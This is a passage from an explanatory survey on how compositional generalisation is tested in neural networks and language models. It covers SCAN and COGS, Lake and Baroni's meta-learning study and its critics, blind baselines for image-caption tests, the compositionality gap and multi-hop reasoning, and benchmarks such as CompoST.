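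The best version helped more where data were scarce. Its BLEU scores for translation between English and either Nepali or Sinhala were 3.6% to 13.1% higher in relative terms, but the absolute gains were small. The largest was from 4.43 to 5.01 for English to Nepali, and translations at that level are very poor. A version that limited attention to a fixed distance had reached 33.6% on "jump", but it did worse than the ordinary Transformer in every translation direction.

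Chaabouni and colleagues also built a translation test modelled on "jump". French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In the training data, eight English nouns each appeared with only one adjective, so "response" occurred with "specific", which follows the noun in French, but never with "new", which precedes it. The 659 test sentences required the opposite order. The best version included both the right noun and the right adjective 14% more often, in relative terms, than the ordinary Transformer. The ordinary Transformer sometimes dropped the adjective or avoided the new order by choosing a synonym, translating "good solution" as "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution".

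The gains on SCAN therefore carried over to a task designed to resemble it and, for one of several versions, to translation with little data, but they did not predict better translation in general. Chaabouni and colleagues still consider SCAN useful, as long as researchers also check new designs on realistic tasks.

### Larger comparisons since 2024

No one seems to have directly repeated the 2023 comparison with today's language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) used SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ together, but it compared only two training methods, too few for a ranking. The closest recent evidence comes from benchmarks of other abilities.

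Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. Rankings on benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension mostly agreed, but a reasoning benchmark often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with other reasoning benchmarks. These benchmarks therefore had convergent validity but lacked discriminant validity, the opposite problem to that of the compositionality tests. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

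Benchmarks with the same answer format also ranked models more similarly. Desai and colleagues distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers graded by another language model. In a regression, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject (0.275 against 0.138).

Kearns suggests that tests of different abilities agree so well because larger language models do better at almost everything. Statistical methods that try to extract separate abilities from benchmark scores therefore tend to recover model size instead. If researchers repeated the 2023 comparison with models of very different sizes, the benchmarks might agree much more without being better tests of composition. A fairer comparison would include models of similar size that differ in design or training.

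Models' ranks also depend on the mix of questions in a benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that sampling test questions in different ways, which changed the mix of subjects, significantly shifted models' ranks in more than half of its comparisons, in both English and Korean.

### Relying on one benchmark

A score on one benchmark supports a claim about that task, with its vocabulary and scoring rule, but it is weak evidence about compositional generalisation in general. In the 2023 results, BART scored far higher than the left-to-right LSTM on COGS, 79% to 21%, but on the three MCD splits of SCAN the LSTM averaged 7% and BART 1%. A researcher who tested only on COGS could therefore have concluded that BART composes better than an LSTM, and one who tested only on the MCD splits could have concluded the opposite, even if both ran their tests correctly.

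Using several benchmarks helps only if they differ in ways that the researcher understands. An average over many SCAN splits would mostly reflect SCAN's peculiarities. Moisio and colleagues think the 2023 disagreement suggests that at least some of the benchmarks have poor construct validity. They doubt that reducing datasets to composition alone will solve the problem, because properties such as answer format still affect the scores. They recommend identifying the variables that influence compositional generalisation and controlling for them when comparing models.

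## Does a high score show that a network composes?

A network can score high on a test of composition without composing. If the test uses chains of functions, for example, the network can reuse an equivalent chain from training. Researchers have found other ways to pass without composing in tests that combine images with text, and they disagree about how much can be concluded from a network's answers alone. Low scores can mislead too, because the test may be unfair or the output format awkward.

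### Image tests that models pass without the image

Vision-language models process both images and text. One of the best known, OpenAI's CLIP, scores how well a caption fits an image. Tests of composition usually pair a photo with two similar captions, only one of which is correct. If the photo shows a girl in white and a man in black, the wrong caption might swap the two colours. The model passes if it gives the correct caption the higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time.

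In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that many of the wrong captions were easy to spot without the photo. Earlier researchers had made them by replacing, swapping or shuffling words according to simple rules, which produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras". Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions alone to Vera, a model that rates how plausible a statement is, and to a second model that rates grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, picking the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

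In a blind baseline, researchers withhold a part of the input that the task should require, such as an image, and measure how well a model still does. If the blind model does as well as one with the full input, a high score is no evidence that a model used the image, let alone that it composed anything. A blind score near chance is less conclusive, because it only rules out the clues that this particular blind model can detect.

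Models can also learn to use such clues in training. A common way to improve CLIP was to train it on wrong captions made by the same kind of rules. On an older type of test, this raised accuracy on captions with a replaced word from 77% to 95%, about the human score. On SugarCrepe, the new test that Hsieh and colleagues built, it raised accuracy only from 85% to 88%, against 99% for people. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, also concluded that attempts to improve these models relied on regularities of language rather than on information in the image.

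To build SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions, then checked by hand that each one was wrong for its photo. They balanced the dataset using ratings from Vera and the grammar model. For each pair of captions, they subtracted the wrong caption's rating from the correct one's, then dropped pairs until every positive difference had a matching negative one, so that neither model's ratings favoured the correct captions overall. The two blind models' accuracy fell to 49–50%. CLIP's best versions came close to human accuracy when the wrong caption named a different object, but all versions were 27 to 50 points below people when two objects or attributes had swapped places.

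*A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) showed that other blind models could still do well on SugarCrepe. The simplest method was to choose the caption to which a language model assigns the higher probability. A language model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, so longer texts tend to be less probable. Many of SugarCrepe's wrong captions add something to the correct one, as when "A teddy bear next to a stuffed fish" becomes "A teddy bear and a stuffed fish and a robot toy". In these cases, the shorter, correct caption is usually the more probable one. The researchers also trained a small model on captions alone, then trained it further on captions from COCO, the photo collection that supplied SugarCrepe's correct captions.

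| Model | Sees the image? | Added attribute | Replaced object | Swapped attributes | Average of all seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Yes | 68% | 91% | 64% | 73% |
| Llama 2, more probable caption | No | 94% | 46% | 70% | 71% |
| Caption model | No | 99% | 58% | 77% | 79% |
| Caption model, further trained on COCO | No | 99% | 71% | 79% | 82% |

CLIP scored 91% on replaced objects, far above the blind scores, so it evidently uses the image there. On swapped attributes, where composition matters most, the blind caption model beat CLIP by 13 points, even without COCO training.

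Udandarao and colleagues conclude that filtering a test against one or two blind models isn't enough, because another model will find a different clue. They recommend taking correct and wrong captions from the same source and asking models to match several captions to several images. When each of two captions fits one of two images, a blind model will choose the same caption for both images and get one wrong. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) still relies on filtering, but uses three text-only models, which often scored well above or below chance before the filtering. Scores far below chance are also a warning, since a model could learn to choose the opposite caption.

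Blind baselines are also useful when test designers cannot remove every clue. On the 960 questions about images in *HumanVQA* (2026), which does not test composition, models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. GPT-6-Luna, a recent model, scored 54% without the image and 88% with it. Reporting both figures shows how much of a score depends on seeing the image.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

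Blind baselines work when researchers can remove a necessary part of the input. In a task like SCAN, every word of the command matters, so researchers have to look for shortcuts in other ways. The most prominent dispute over whether a high score shows composition is about such a task.

Meta-learning means practising on many small tasks to learn new ones quickly. Lake and Baroni (2023) used it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* to train an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. They call this meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

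Training consists of 100,000 short tasks called episodes. Each episode has its own grammar, a set of rules for turning strings of invented words into rows of coloured circles. The network never sees the grammar. It gets up to 14 study examples (instructions with their outputs) and a query (an instruction without its output). Because the words change meaning between episodes, the network can't rely on memorising "dax" as red and has to work out the meanings from the study examples each time. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it handles a new grammar only by reading the new study examples.

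These instructions follow the grammar that Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people:

| Instruction | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax | RED | Each of four words stands for one colour |
| dax fep | RED RED RED | "fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN | "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED | "kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side |
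| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN | "kiki" applies last, to the result of "blicket" |

One of the colour words appears only on its own in the study examples, as "jump" does in SCAN, and the queries combine it with the function words.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples and ten queries. The examples stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to memorise them. People gave exactly the right output 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when it was longer than any in the study examples. Their errors had patterns, and in 24% of them the participant translated each word as a single circle, as if "fep" were also a colour.

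To make the network resemble people, Lake and Baroni sometimes replaced the correct answers in training with errors of these kinds, about as often as people made them. In the most successful of ten training runs, the answer the network gave the highest probability was right for every query. When they instead sampled answers from the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right, close to the human figure. For longer outputs, 77.8% were right. The similar overall accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network was trained on human-like errors in roughly human proportions.

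The method also worked on existing benchmarks when Lake and Baroni varied the meanings of the words between episodes. On SCAN's "jump" split, the error rate fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. On the lexical cases of COGS, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases of COGS.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge because a standard network can be as systematic as people if it practises composition. They also reported that the network doesn't automatically handle forms of generalisation it hasn't practised, and that it fails on episodes that differ in kind from those it trained on. They had not tested the method on the full complexity of natural language, and they did not claim that children learn this way.

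### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, question whether the high scores show that the network infers and applies rules. They distinguish three levels of evidence for composition:

- Benchmark evidence is accuracy on a fixed set of test items. It is the weakest level, because training and test items may share regularities that a network can exploit.
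- Behavioural evidence comes from changing the structure of the items step by step and checking whether the network still applies the rules in the study examples.
- Grammar-level evidence is the strongest. Researchers would have to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and show that it accounts for the network's answers.

Willkomm and colleagues collected evidence at the first two levels. They retrained Lake and Baroni's Transformer and an LSTM with an added memory, and tested the networks that Lake and Baroni released.

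The retrained Transformer scored 95.2% and the LSTM 87.8% on 2,000 queries from the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni set aside for validation. The grammars in these episodes were new, but mostly because they gave words and colours new roles. If one ignores which word names which rule, 178 of the 200 grammars use a combination of three function rules that also occurs in training. Another 21 combine familiar rules in a new way, and only one contains an unfamiliar rule. A network could therefore do well by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word names which rule.

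This count does not cover the grammar used in the comparison with people. Lake and Baroni kept that grammar out of training in any form, even with its words and colours swapped, but its individual rules were of a familiar kind.

The networks also did worse on some types of query than their average scores suggest. Both scored above 99% on queries without functions, but when the main function took whole strings on both sides, as "kiki" does, the Transformer scored 74% and the LSTM 49%. Easy types of query made up about three-quarters of the validation set, which raised the average.

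### Longer inputs, new rules and chains of two rules

At the behavioural level, accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, even though all the lengths up to eight words occurred in training:

| Words in the query | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 10.5% |
| 9 (longer than any in training) | 16.3% | – |

Both networks reproduced the study examples at least 99% of the time at lengths up to eight, so they could read and copy long inputs. Length was not the only difficulty. On seven-word inputs to a rule that reverses two strings, the Transformer got 74–78% right when one string was a single word, but only 36–51% when both were longer.

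Willkomm and colleagues tested the Transformer on 19 function rules built from pieces that had occurred in training but never in the same rule. It scored 95%, almost the same as on familiar rules. But it failed when a rule broke a pattern that all the training grammars shared. In training, for example, every colour word stood for a single circle. In one test, the study examples implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW. The network reproduced all of these examples correctly, but when asked for "dax" alone, it still answered with one circle.

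The most telling test used two simple functions in the same episode. The function f swaps what stands on either side of it, g keeps the order, and f applies after g. For the words red, green, blue and pink, the query "red f green g blue f pink" can be solved in two steps. The part "green g blue f pink" gives pink, green, blue. Then the first f moves red to the end, which gives pink, green, blue, red.

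The study examples showed both functions and both ways of combining them in pairs. When Willkomm and colleagues posed the two steps as separate queries, with the correct result of the first filled into the second, the Transformer got both right 98.8% of the time, but it never got the whole query right. In 80.5% of cases, it answered as if all three functions were f, which here would give pink, blue, green, red. For the matching chain with two g's and one f, where g applies last, it got both steps right every time but the whole query right only 2.6% of the time.

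Length can't explain this failure, because the Transformer was perfect on queries of the same length with three f's. Human-like errors in the training data can't explain it either, because a network that Lake and Baroni trained only on correct answers failed in the same way. Too little training on combinations may be part of the cause, since 76.5% of the training queries applied at most one function. But a system that had the two rules would not need training on their combination. This is a clear failure under McCurdy and colleagues' definition of compositional behaviour, because the network gets the whole wrong even though it gets the parts right.

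Networks can also handle a complex combination correctly but fail on the simpler combinations inside it. *Consistency of Compositional Generalization across Multiple Levels* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about images. A model that understands the new combination of "golden dog" with "white cat" should also understand "golden cat". A model earns credit on the paper's consistency score only if it handles both the complex combination and the simpler ones. Even models with 37 billion parameters reached only about 40%.

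### What the critics found that Lake and Baroni had not expected

Lake and Baroni anticipated some of these failures. They reported the failure on SCAN's length split, and the limits they stated include the collapse beyond eight words and the trouble with unpractised kinds of rule. They did not mention the decline at lengths common to training and test, or the failure to join two steps that the network can do separately. Nor would a reader expect from their stated limits that the network succeeds on new mixtures of familiar pieces but fails after one small change to a rule, even when the study examples show the changed rule equally often. Willkomm and colleagues infer that the network inserts new words into familiar patterns and does not work out the rules.

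Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They kept the grammar and study examples from the comparison with people and changed only the query. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the released network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours and 25 incorrectly under every assignment. One of the other 24 differed by a single word from a query that Lake and Baroni had reported as a success. The network answered it correctly in 46% of the assignments, ranging from 16% when yellow was the colour shown only on its own to 62% when it was green, although nothing in the rules makes yellow harder than green. The comparison between the two queries is a little unfair, because the correct answer to the successful one is six circles of one colour, so mixing up their order doesn't change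 the answer.

The same network learned words meaning "repeat two times" up to "repeat eight times", the range it had practised, but not "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, the networks couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although they had practised lengths three and five. The researchers expect that people would fill this gap easily.

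Nobody has yet tested people on these harder items, so Willkomm and colleagues say that their results don't refute the claim that the network makes mistakes where people do. People missed about a fifth of the original queries, so they might do worse on an eight-word query than on a two-word one. It would be much more surprising if they almost always solved both steps of a chain separately but never the whole chain.

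### Looking inside the network

Willkomm and colleagues did not attempt the grammar level, which would need evidence from inside the network. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, argue that such evidence is necessary even when a network's score is perfect. Their networks receive a picture of a coloured shape on a black background and an instruction to move it six pixels left or up (the Translate task) or to turn it by 90 or 180 degrees (the Rotate task). Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations for each task. Four of these occur in training. Three of the others differ from a training combination in one respect, and the last differs in two. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

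A Transformer, a convolutional network, a plain fully connected network and a network designed to recognise objects produced no correct pictures on Translate's hardest combination. A network that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed scored 100%. It can change a picture only by moving whole rows and columns of pixels, which suits shifting a shape but not turning it. Like the others, it failed to generalise on Rotate.

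The last layer of this network records which input pixel each output pixel came from, which shows how the network solved Translate. It moved the black background along with the shape. The picture still came out right because all black pixels look the same, but the layer contained no sign that the network treated the shape as a separate object. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that the score came from the network's built-in preference for rows and columns, not from parts it could reuse elsewhere.

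On Translate alone, the network arguably did behave compositionally, because "move every row up by six" is a reusable rule and the network applied it correctly to new shapes and colours. Inspecting the network explained why this success would not carry over to Rotate, but a second test also showed that it would not, without any look inside. The experiment therefore supports testing on several tasks at least as strongly as it supports inspecting networks.

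*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* explains why the two kinds of evidence can come apart. Behavioural systematicity concerns a network's outputs, and representational systematicity concerns whether its internal states consist of reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about internal states. What one can infer from a score depends on the test:

- If a network passes a test that a shortcut can also solve, the score reveals nothing about its internal states.
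- If it passes a test that really requires systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer systematic representations. Only inspection could confirm this. A network that passed without such representations would overcome their challenge.
- If it fails a test of that kind, it may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and not use them.

Kobayashi and colleagues observed the last possibility in a 2024 experiment that the survey describes. They could read a task's hidden variables from a Transformer's internal states, but the network did not use these variables on new combinations and failed on them.

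In the 2022 talk *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that success on unseen combinations is neither necessary nor sufficient for compositional representations. It isn't sufficient partly because nobody can fully inspect the training data of large models, so a combination that seems new may not be. Networks also represent inputs as points in a space, so a network may place an unseen input between familiar ones without composing it from their parts. Success isn't necessary because a compositional system can make mistakes. For example, it may misperceive a blue square as red and then correctly combine "red" and "square", or it may let strong expectations outweigh what it sees.

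Pavlick proposes requirements that researchers can check inside a network, and tests them on networks that learned 18 invented names for drawings, one for each combination of shape, layout and type of line. In one check, the researchers trained a small classifier to read the layout from the network's internal states, then removed the information the classifier used. The shape and type of line remained readable, as required. If these parts also cause the final answer, a network without layout information should give similar probabilities to names that differ only in layout. The evidence for this causal role was less clear, and Pavlick concluded only that the parts "might be causally implicated" in the whole.

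Evidence from inside a network is also limited, because a classifier can often read a property from the network's states even when the network does not use it. Finding a part therefore does not show that the network composes with it. According to the survey on behavioural and representational systematicity, the evidence for systematic representations in Transformers is mixed. Willkomm and colleagues point out that existing analyses have found the mechanisms behind single tasks, such as applying one function, but never a whole grammar, so no network has yet met the grammar-level standard.

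### Judging people by their behaviour

It may seem unfair to demand that networks meet the strongest standard when nobody can yet meet it. Nobody has recovered a grammar from a human brain and shown that it accounts for what the person says, either. The evidence that people compose is that they understand new sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn also inferred structured thoughts from behaviour, namely the sentences that native speakers can say and understand. Lake and Baroni add that people are not purely algebraic, and that settling the debate requires comparing people and machines side by side. On this view, a network that matched people on a wide range of tests would have as good a claim to compose as people do.

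Goodale and Mascarenhas reject this reply. They argue that systematicity is a property of the system that produces the behaviour, so imitating the behaviour can't establish it. They illustrate this with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is a relation such as "sees". A list of the four sentences would produce perfectly systematic behaviour. But if every speaker knew all four and never just three, the list would not explain why, whereas an analysis into a, b and R would. A few errors don't disprove the ability either, since a person who has it may still fail on a sentence when tired or distracted.

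Researchers disagree over whether behavioural tests are enough, and they may disagree partly because they want to answer different questions. Behavioural tests can show whether a network will handle new combinations in use, provided that the tests vary enough to expose shortcuts. But a network that gives the same answers as people doesn't necessarily explain human thought, so researchers who want such an explanation need further evidence.

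Even for the practical question, behaviour is better evidence of compositional ability in people than in networks. The participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment had not practised on 100,000 similar grammars, as the network had, so their success is harder to explain as familiarity with the task. People also show this ability in everyday conversation, on sentences that no test designer chose, while the evidence for a network often comes from one or two benchmarks.

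## How should large pretrained language models be tested?

A compositional split works only if researchers control everything the network has learned from. Pretraining data cover a large part of the web, including many sentences about people who like, feed or photograph hedgehogs, so the use of "hedgehog" as an object in COGS is not new to a pretrained model. Researchers usually can't check what the pretraining data contain, either. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) point out in *CompoST* that many developers don't publish these data. Published data are so large that researchers can search them for exact strings but little else.

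### Words the model already knows

Two years after COGS came out, its designers and a third researcher measured how much this exposure raises scores. They took T5, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of English web text, and trained it further on COGS. It scored 83% on the generalisation set. They then replaced the 21 words on which the lexical cases depend and repeated the training. In one version the replacements were invented strings such as "bahufowu", and the researchers searched the pretraining corpus to check that it didn't contain them. In the other they were new entries in T5's vocabulary, whose vectors pretraining had never adjusted.

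| Replacement for words like "hedgehog" | Whole generalisation set | Lexical cases only | Same words in familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real English words) | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New entries with random vectors | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New entries with an average of existing vectors | 6% | 7% | 38% |

The researchers concluded that earlier studies had overestimated T5's accuracy by 14 to 51 points. The control in the last column, which gives the accuracy on new sentences where the replaced word keeps its position from training, makes this harder to interpret. With invented strings, T5 did about as badly in familiar positions as in new ones, so most of the loss seems to come from handling an odd word rather than from recombining it. With random vectors, T5 used the word correctly 79% of the time in familiar positions but only 37% in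 new ones, which is a failure to recombine.

New vectors may be unfair to pretrained models, though. In a further experiment, a small T5 scored 75% on this version without pretraining and 28% after pretraining on a trillion tokens. One possible reason is that pretraining arranges a model's other vectors in a way that a new random vector doesn't fit.

Exposure to the test words also doesn't explain all the effects of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining on text in other languages, or only on computer code, significantly raised scores on SCAN and COGS, although both are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered them. Code contains many English words, so the code result weakens the exposure explanation but doesn't rule it out.

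Where researchers can't replace the words, they can estimate which combinations were in a model's training data. Peng, Uselis and colleagues did this for CLIP models in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. They used the photo collection COCO as a stand-in for part of the training data and sorted test items by whether their attribute-object pairings occur in it. On synthetic images, where they knew exactly what the models had been trained on, accuracy fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar.

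### The compositionality gap

A different approach is to find out whether a model knows the parts of a question and then ask for the whole. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-3 models and two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic facts. They called the shortfall the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, extended the measurement to newer models:

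gap = (questions with every step right but the whole wrong) / (questions with every step right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a simple example with 20 two-step questions, one of which goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. The small model Qwen3-1.7B got all 20 first steps and all 20 second steps right, but only 12 of the combined questions, a gap of (20 − 12) / 20 = 40%. With the combined questions worded differently, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. A typical error was to stop halfway, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

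Researchers need the results for each question, because totals aren't always enough to calculate the gap. For example, Llama-3.2-1B got 19 first steps, 20 second steps and 12 combined questions right. If one of those 12 was a question whose first step it missed, the gap is 8/19, or 42%. Otherwise it is 7/19, or 37%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick wrote 18 two-step tasks, such as translating the opposite of a word into Spanish or finding the birth year of a book's author. They gave the models ten solved examples before each question. On four of the tasks, with 100 questions each, the compositionality gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but it didn't shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion models.

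Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers made a larger difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which does this, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't. DeepSeek's models had gaps of 31% with reasoning and 41% without. Khandelwal and Pavlick hesitate to credit reasoning alone for o4-mini's result, because little is public about how OpenAI's models work and the models can also use external tools.

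The gap counts only wrong answers to the whole question, so it misses a model that recalls the right answer from memory. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the middle step inside a small Llama 3 model. When the model gave the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in its internal states before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even when the year was correct. Their method may have missed something, but a right answer evidently doesn't guarantee that the model took the steps the question describes.

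### Ruling out memorised answers

A model may correctly name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands just because it associates the tower with Paris, without first identifying the country as France. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore drop every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. For instance, they would drop a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born if she and the United States had often appeared together in the training text.

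Invented facts are a stricter control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts and had to be answered immediately. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. This suggests that a model needs some prior practice with a fact before it can use that fact as a middle step. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its models learned facts about 100,000 people and correctly answered up to 97% of single-step questions about a held-out group, but they mostly failed to combine the facts. For example, they mostly could not give the birthday of someone's friend even when they knew who the friend was and when that person was born.

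A third kind of test puts all the facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the model reads three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then has to give a year without writing anything first. Guessing gets a third of the questions right. Among models pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest Transformers, with eight billion parameters, reached about 50%. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question.

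Much larger commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-step and 7% of the three-step questions correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further still, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal comparison with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new prompts. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number is the length of an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on the airport of a certain city, and the questions differ in how they identify the city:

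| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| "Belgrade" | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the river is the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Ulm is Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The author estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, and Sol two or three. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Each figure rests on only 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, and the author picked these examples as the most instructive. Still, adding steps to a question in this way is a good design. The final steps stay the same from row to row, so the fall in accuracy comes from the added ones, and probably nobody has written out the answer to the longest version.

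### Problems that grow

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, also varied the number of steps, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a task of choosing numbers from a list. They drew each problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, with arrows from each result to those that depend on it. To multiply 7 by 49, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to get 343. A problem's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and its width is roughly how many results one has to keep in mind at once.

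In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right with no examples in its prompt, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The trained model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples spelled out every step.

The same experiments explain why partly right answers can mislead. Dziri and colleagues measured how much a few input digits reveal about an output digit:

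relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Relative information gain, (H(Y) − H(Y|X))/H(Y), is the share of the uncertainty about an output digit Y that disappears once the input digits X are known. For the last digit of a product, the gain is 1 if X contains the last digits of both factors. In 7 × 49 = 343, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 already fixes the final 3. A model can therefore get this digit right without multiplying the full numbers. The tested models learned such patterns, so giving credit for partly correct answers can reward shortcuts.

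These scores are out of date. A current model that can run code has no trouble with multiplication, and Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that language models now solve superhuman tasks but are still unreliable at composition. Testing a model on larger and larger problems until it fails is still common, and this design has two pitfalls.

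*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, 2025) reported that models that reason at length solved small puzzles but failed on larger ones. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. A boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across, so failing with six pairs isn't evidence that a model reasons poorly.

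The other objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the answer for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, which was more than the models of the time could write. But some models failed at around ten disks, where the answer would have fitted, so the output limit can't explain every failure. Designers of such tests can check for this problem beforehand by running a solver on every item and comparing the length of the shortest correct answer with the model's output limit.

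### Giving the model every part

Schmidt and colleagues designed CompoST for models whose training data nobody can inspect. The model must turn an English question into a query for DBpedia, a public database of facts taken from Wikipedia. One training question is "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?", and another asks who is both the spouse of Michelle Obama and a parent of Malia Obama. The test question combines them by asking who is both the spouse of Robinson's child and a parent of Malia.

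Each question corresponds to a small network of linked facts, and the researchers also generated a question for every connected piece of that network. They therefore know whether a set of smaller questions contains everything a given test question needs. There are three datasets with 2,803 questions each. The training questions correspond to pieces with up to 75% of a network's links in the easy dataset, up to 50% in the medium one, and up to 25% in the hard one.

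The score, F1, compares the results that the model's query returns with the correct ones and runs from 0 to 1. These are the best test scores for each method:

| Dataset | Examples in the prompt | Further training | Every part of the question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The middle column is for GPT-4o-mini, which scored at least 0.92 on its own training questions. In the last column, the prompt contains up to ten smaller questions with their queries, which together cover the test question. The model only has to combine them, so its pretraining data matters much less, yet no model scored above 0.57.

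The low scores in the first column are weaker evidence about composition, because writing a query also requires a model to know DBpedia's own names for relations like "spouse". With examples in the prompt, the best model reached only 0.51 even on questions about a single fact from the hard dataset. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that counts a right answer as a success only if the model also got all the smaller questions within the larger one right. It counts a wrong answer as a failure of composition only if the model got enough smaller questions right to cover the larger one. After further training, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.31, 0.22 and 0.10 on the three test sets.

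Schmidt and colleagues tested five language models. The largest whose size is known is Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none of the five is a dedicated reasoning model like o4-mini, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Asking for the rule

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows the model the whole dataset, without a split, and asks it to write a program that reproduces the data. The inputs are the 16 four-letter strings that can be made with two possible letters at each position. Each output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars, and each letter of the input determines four of the 16 cells.

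A model that has understood the structure can write a program with eight rules, one for each letter at each position. A model that hasn't can still write a correct program by listing all 16 examples. To tell them apart, Xu and colleagues convert the program into a table of rules and add up its size L, counting one for every letter and every cell in a rule. Each wrong output adds 20, the cost of listing that example in full. The score is

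C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

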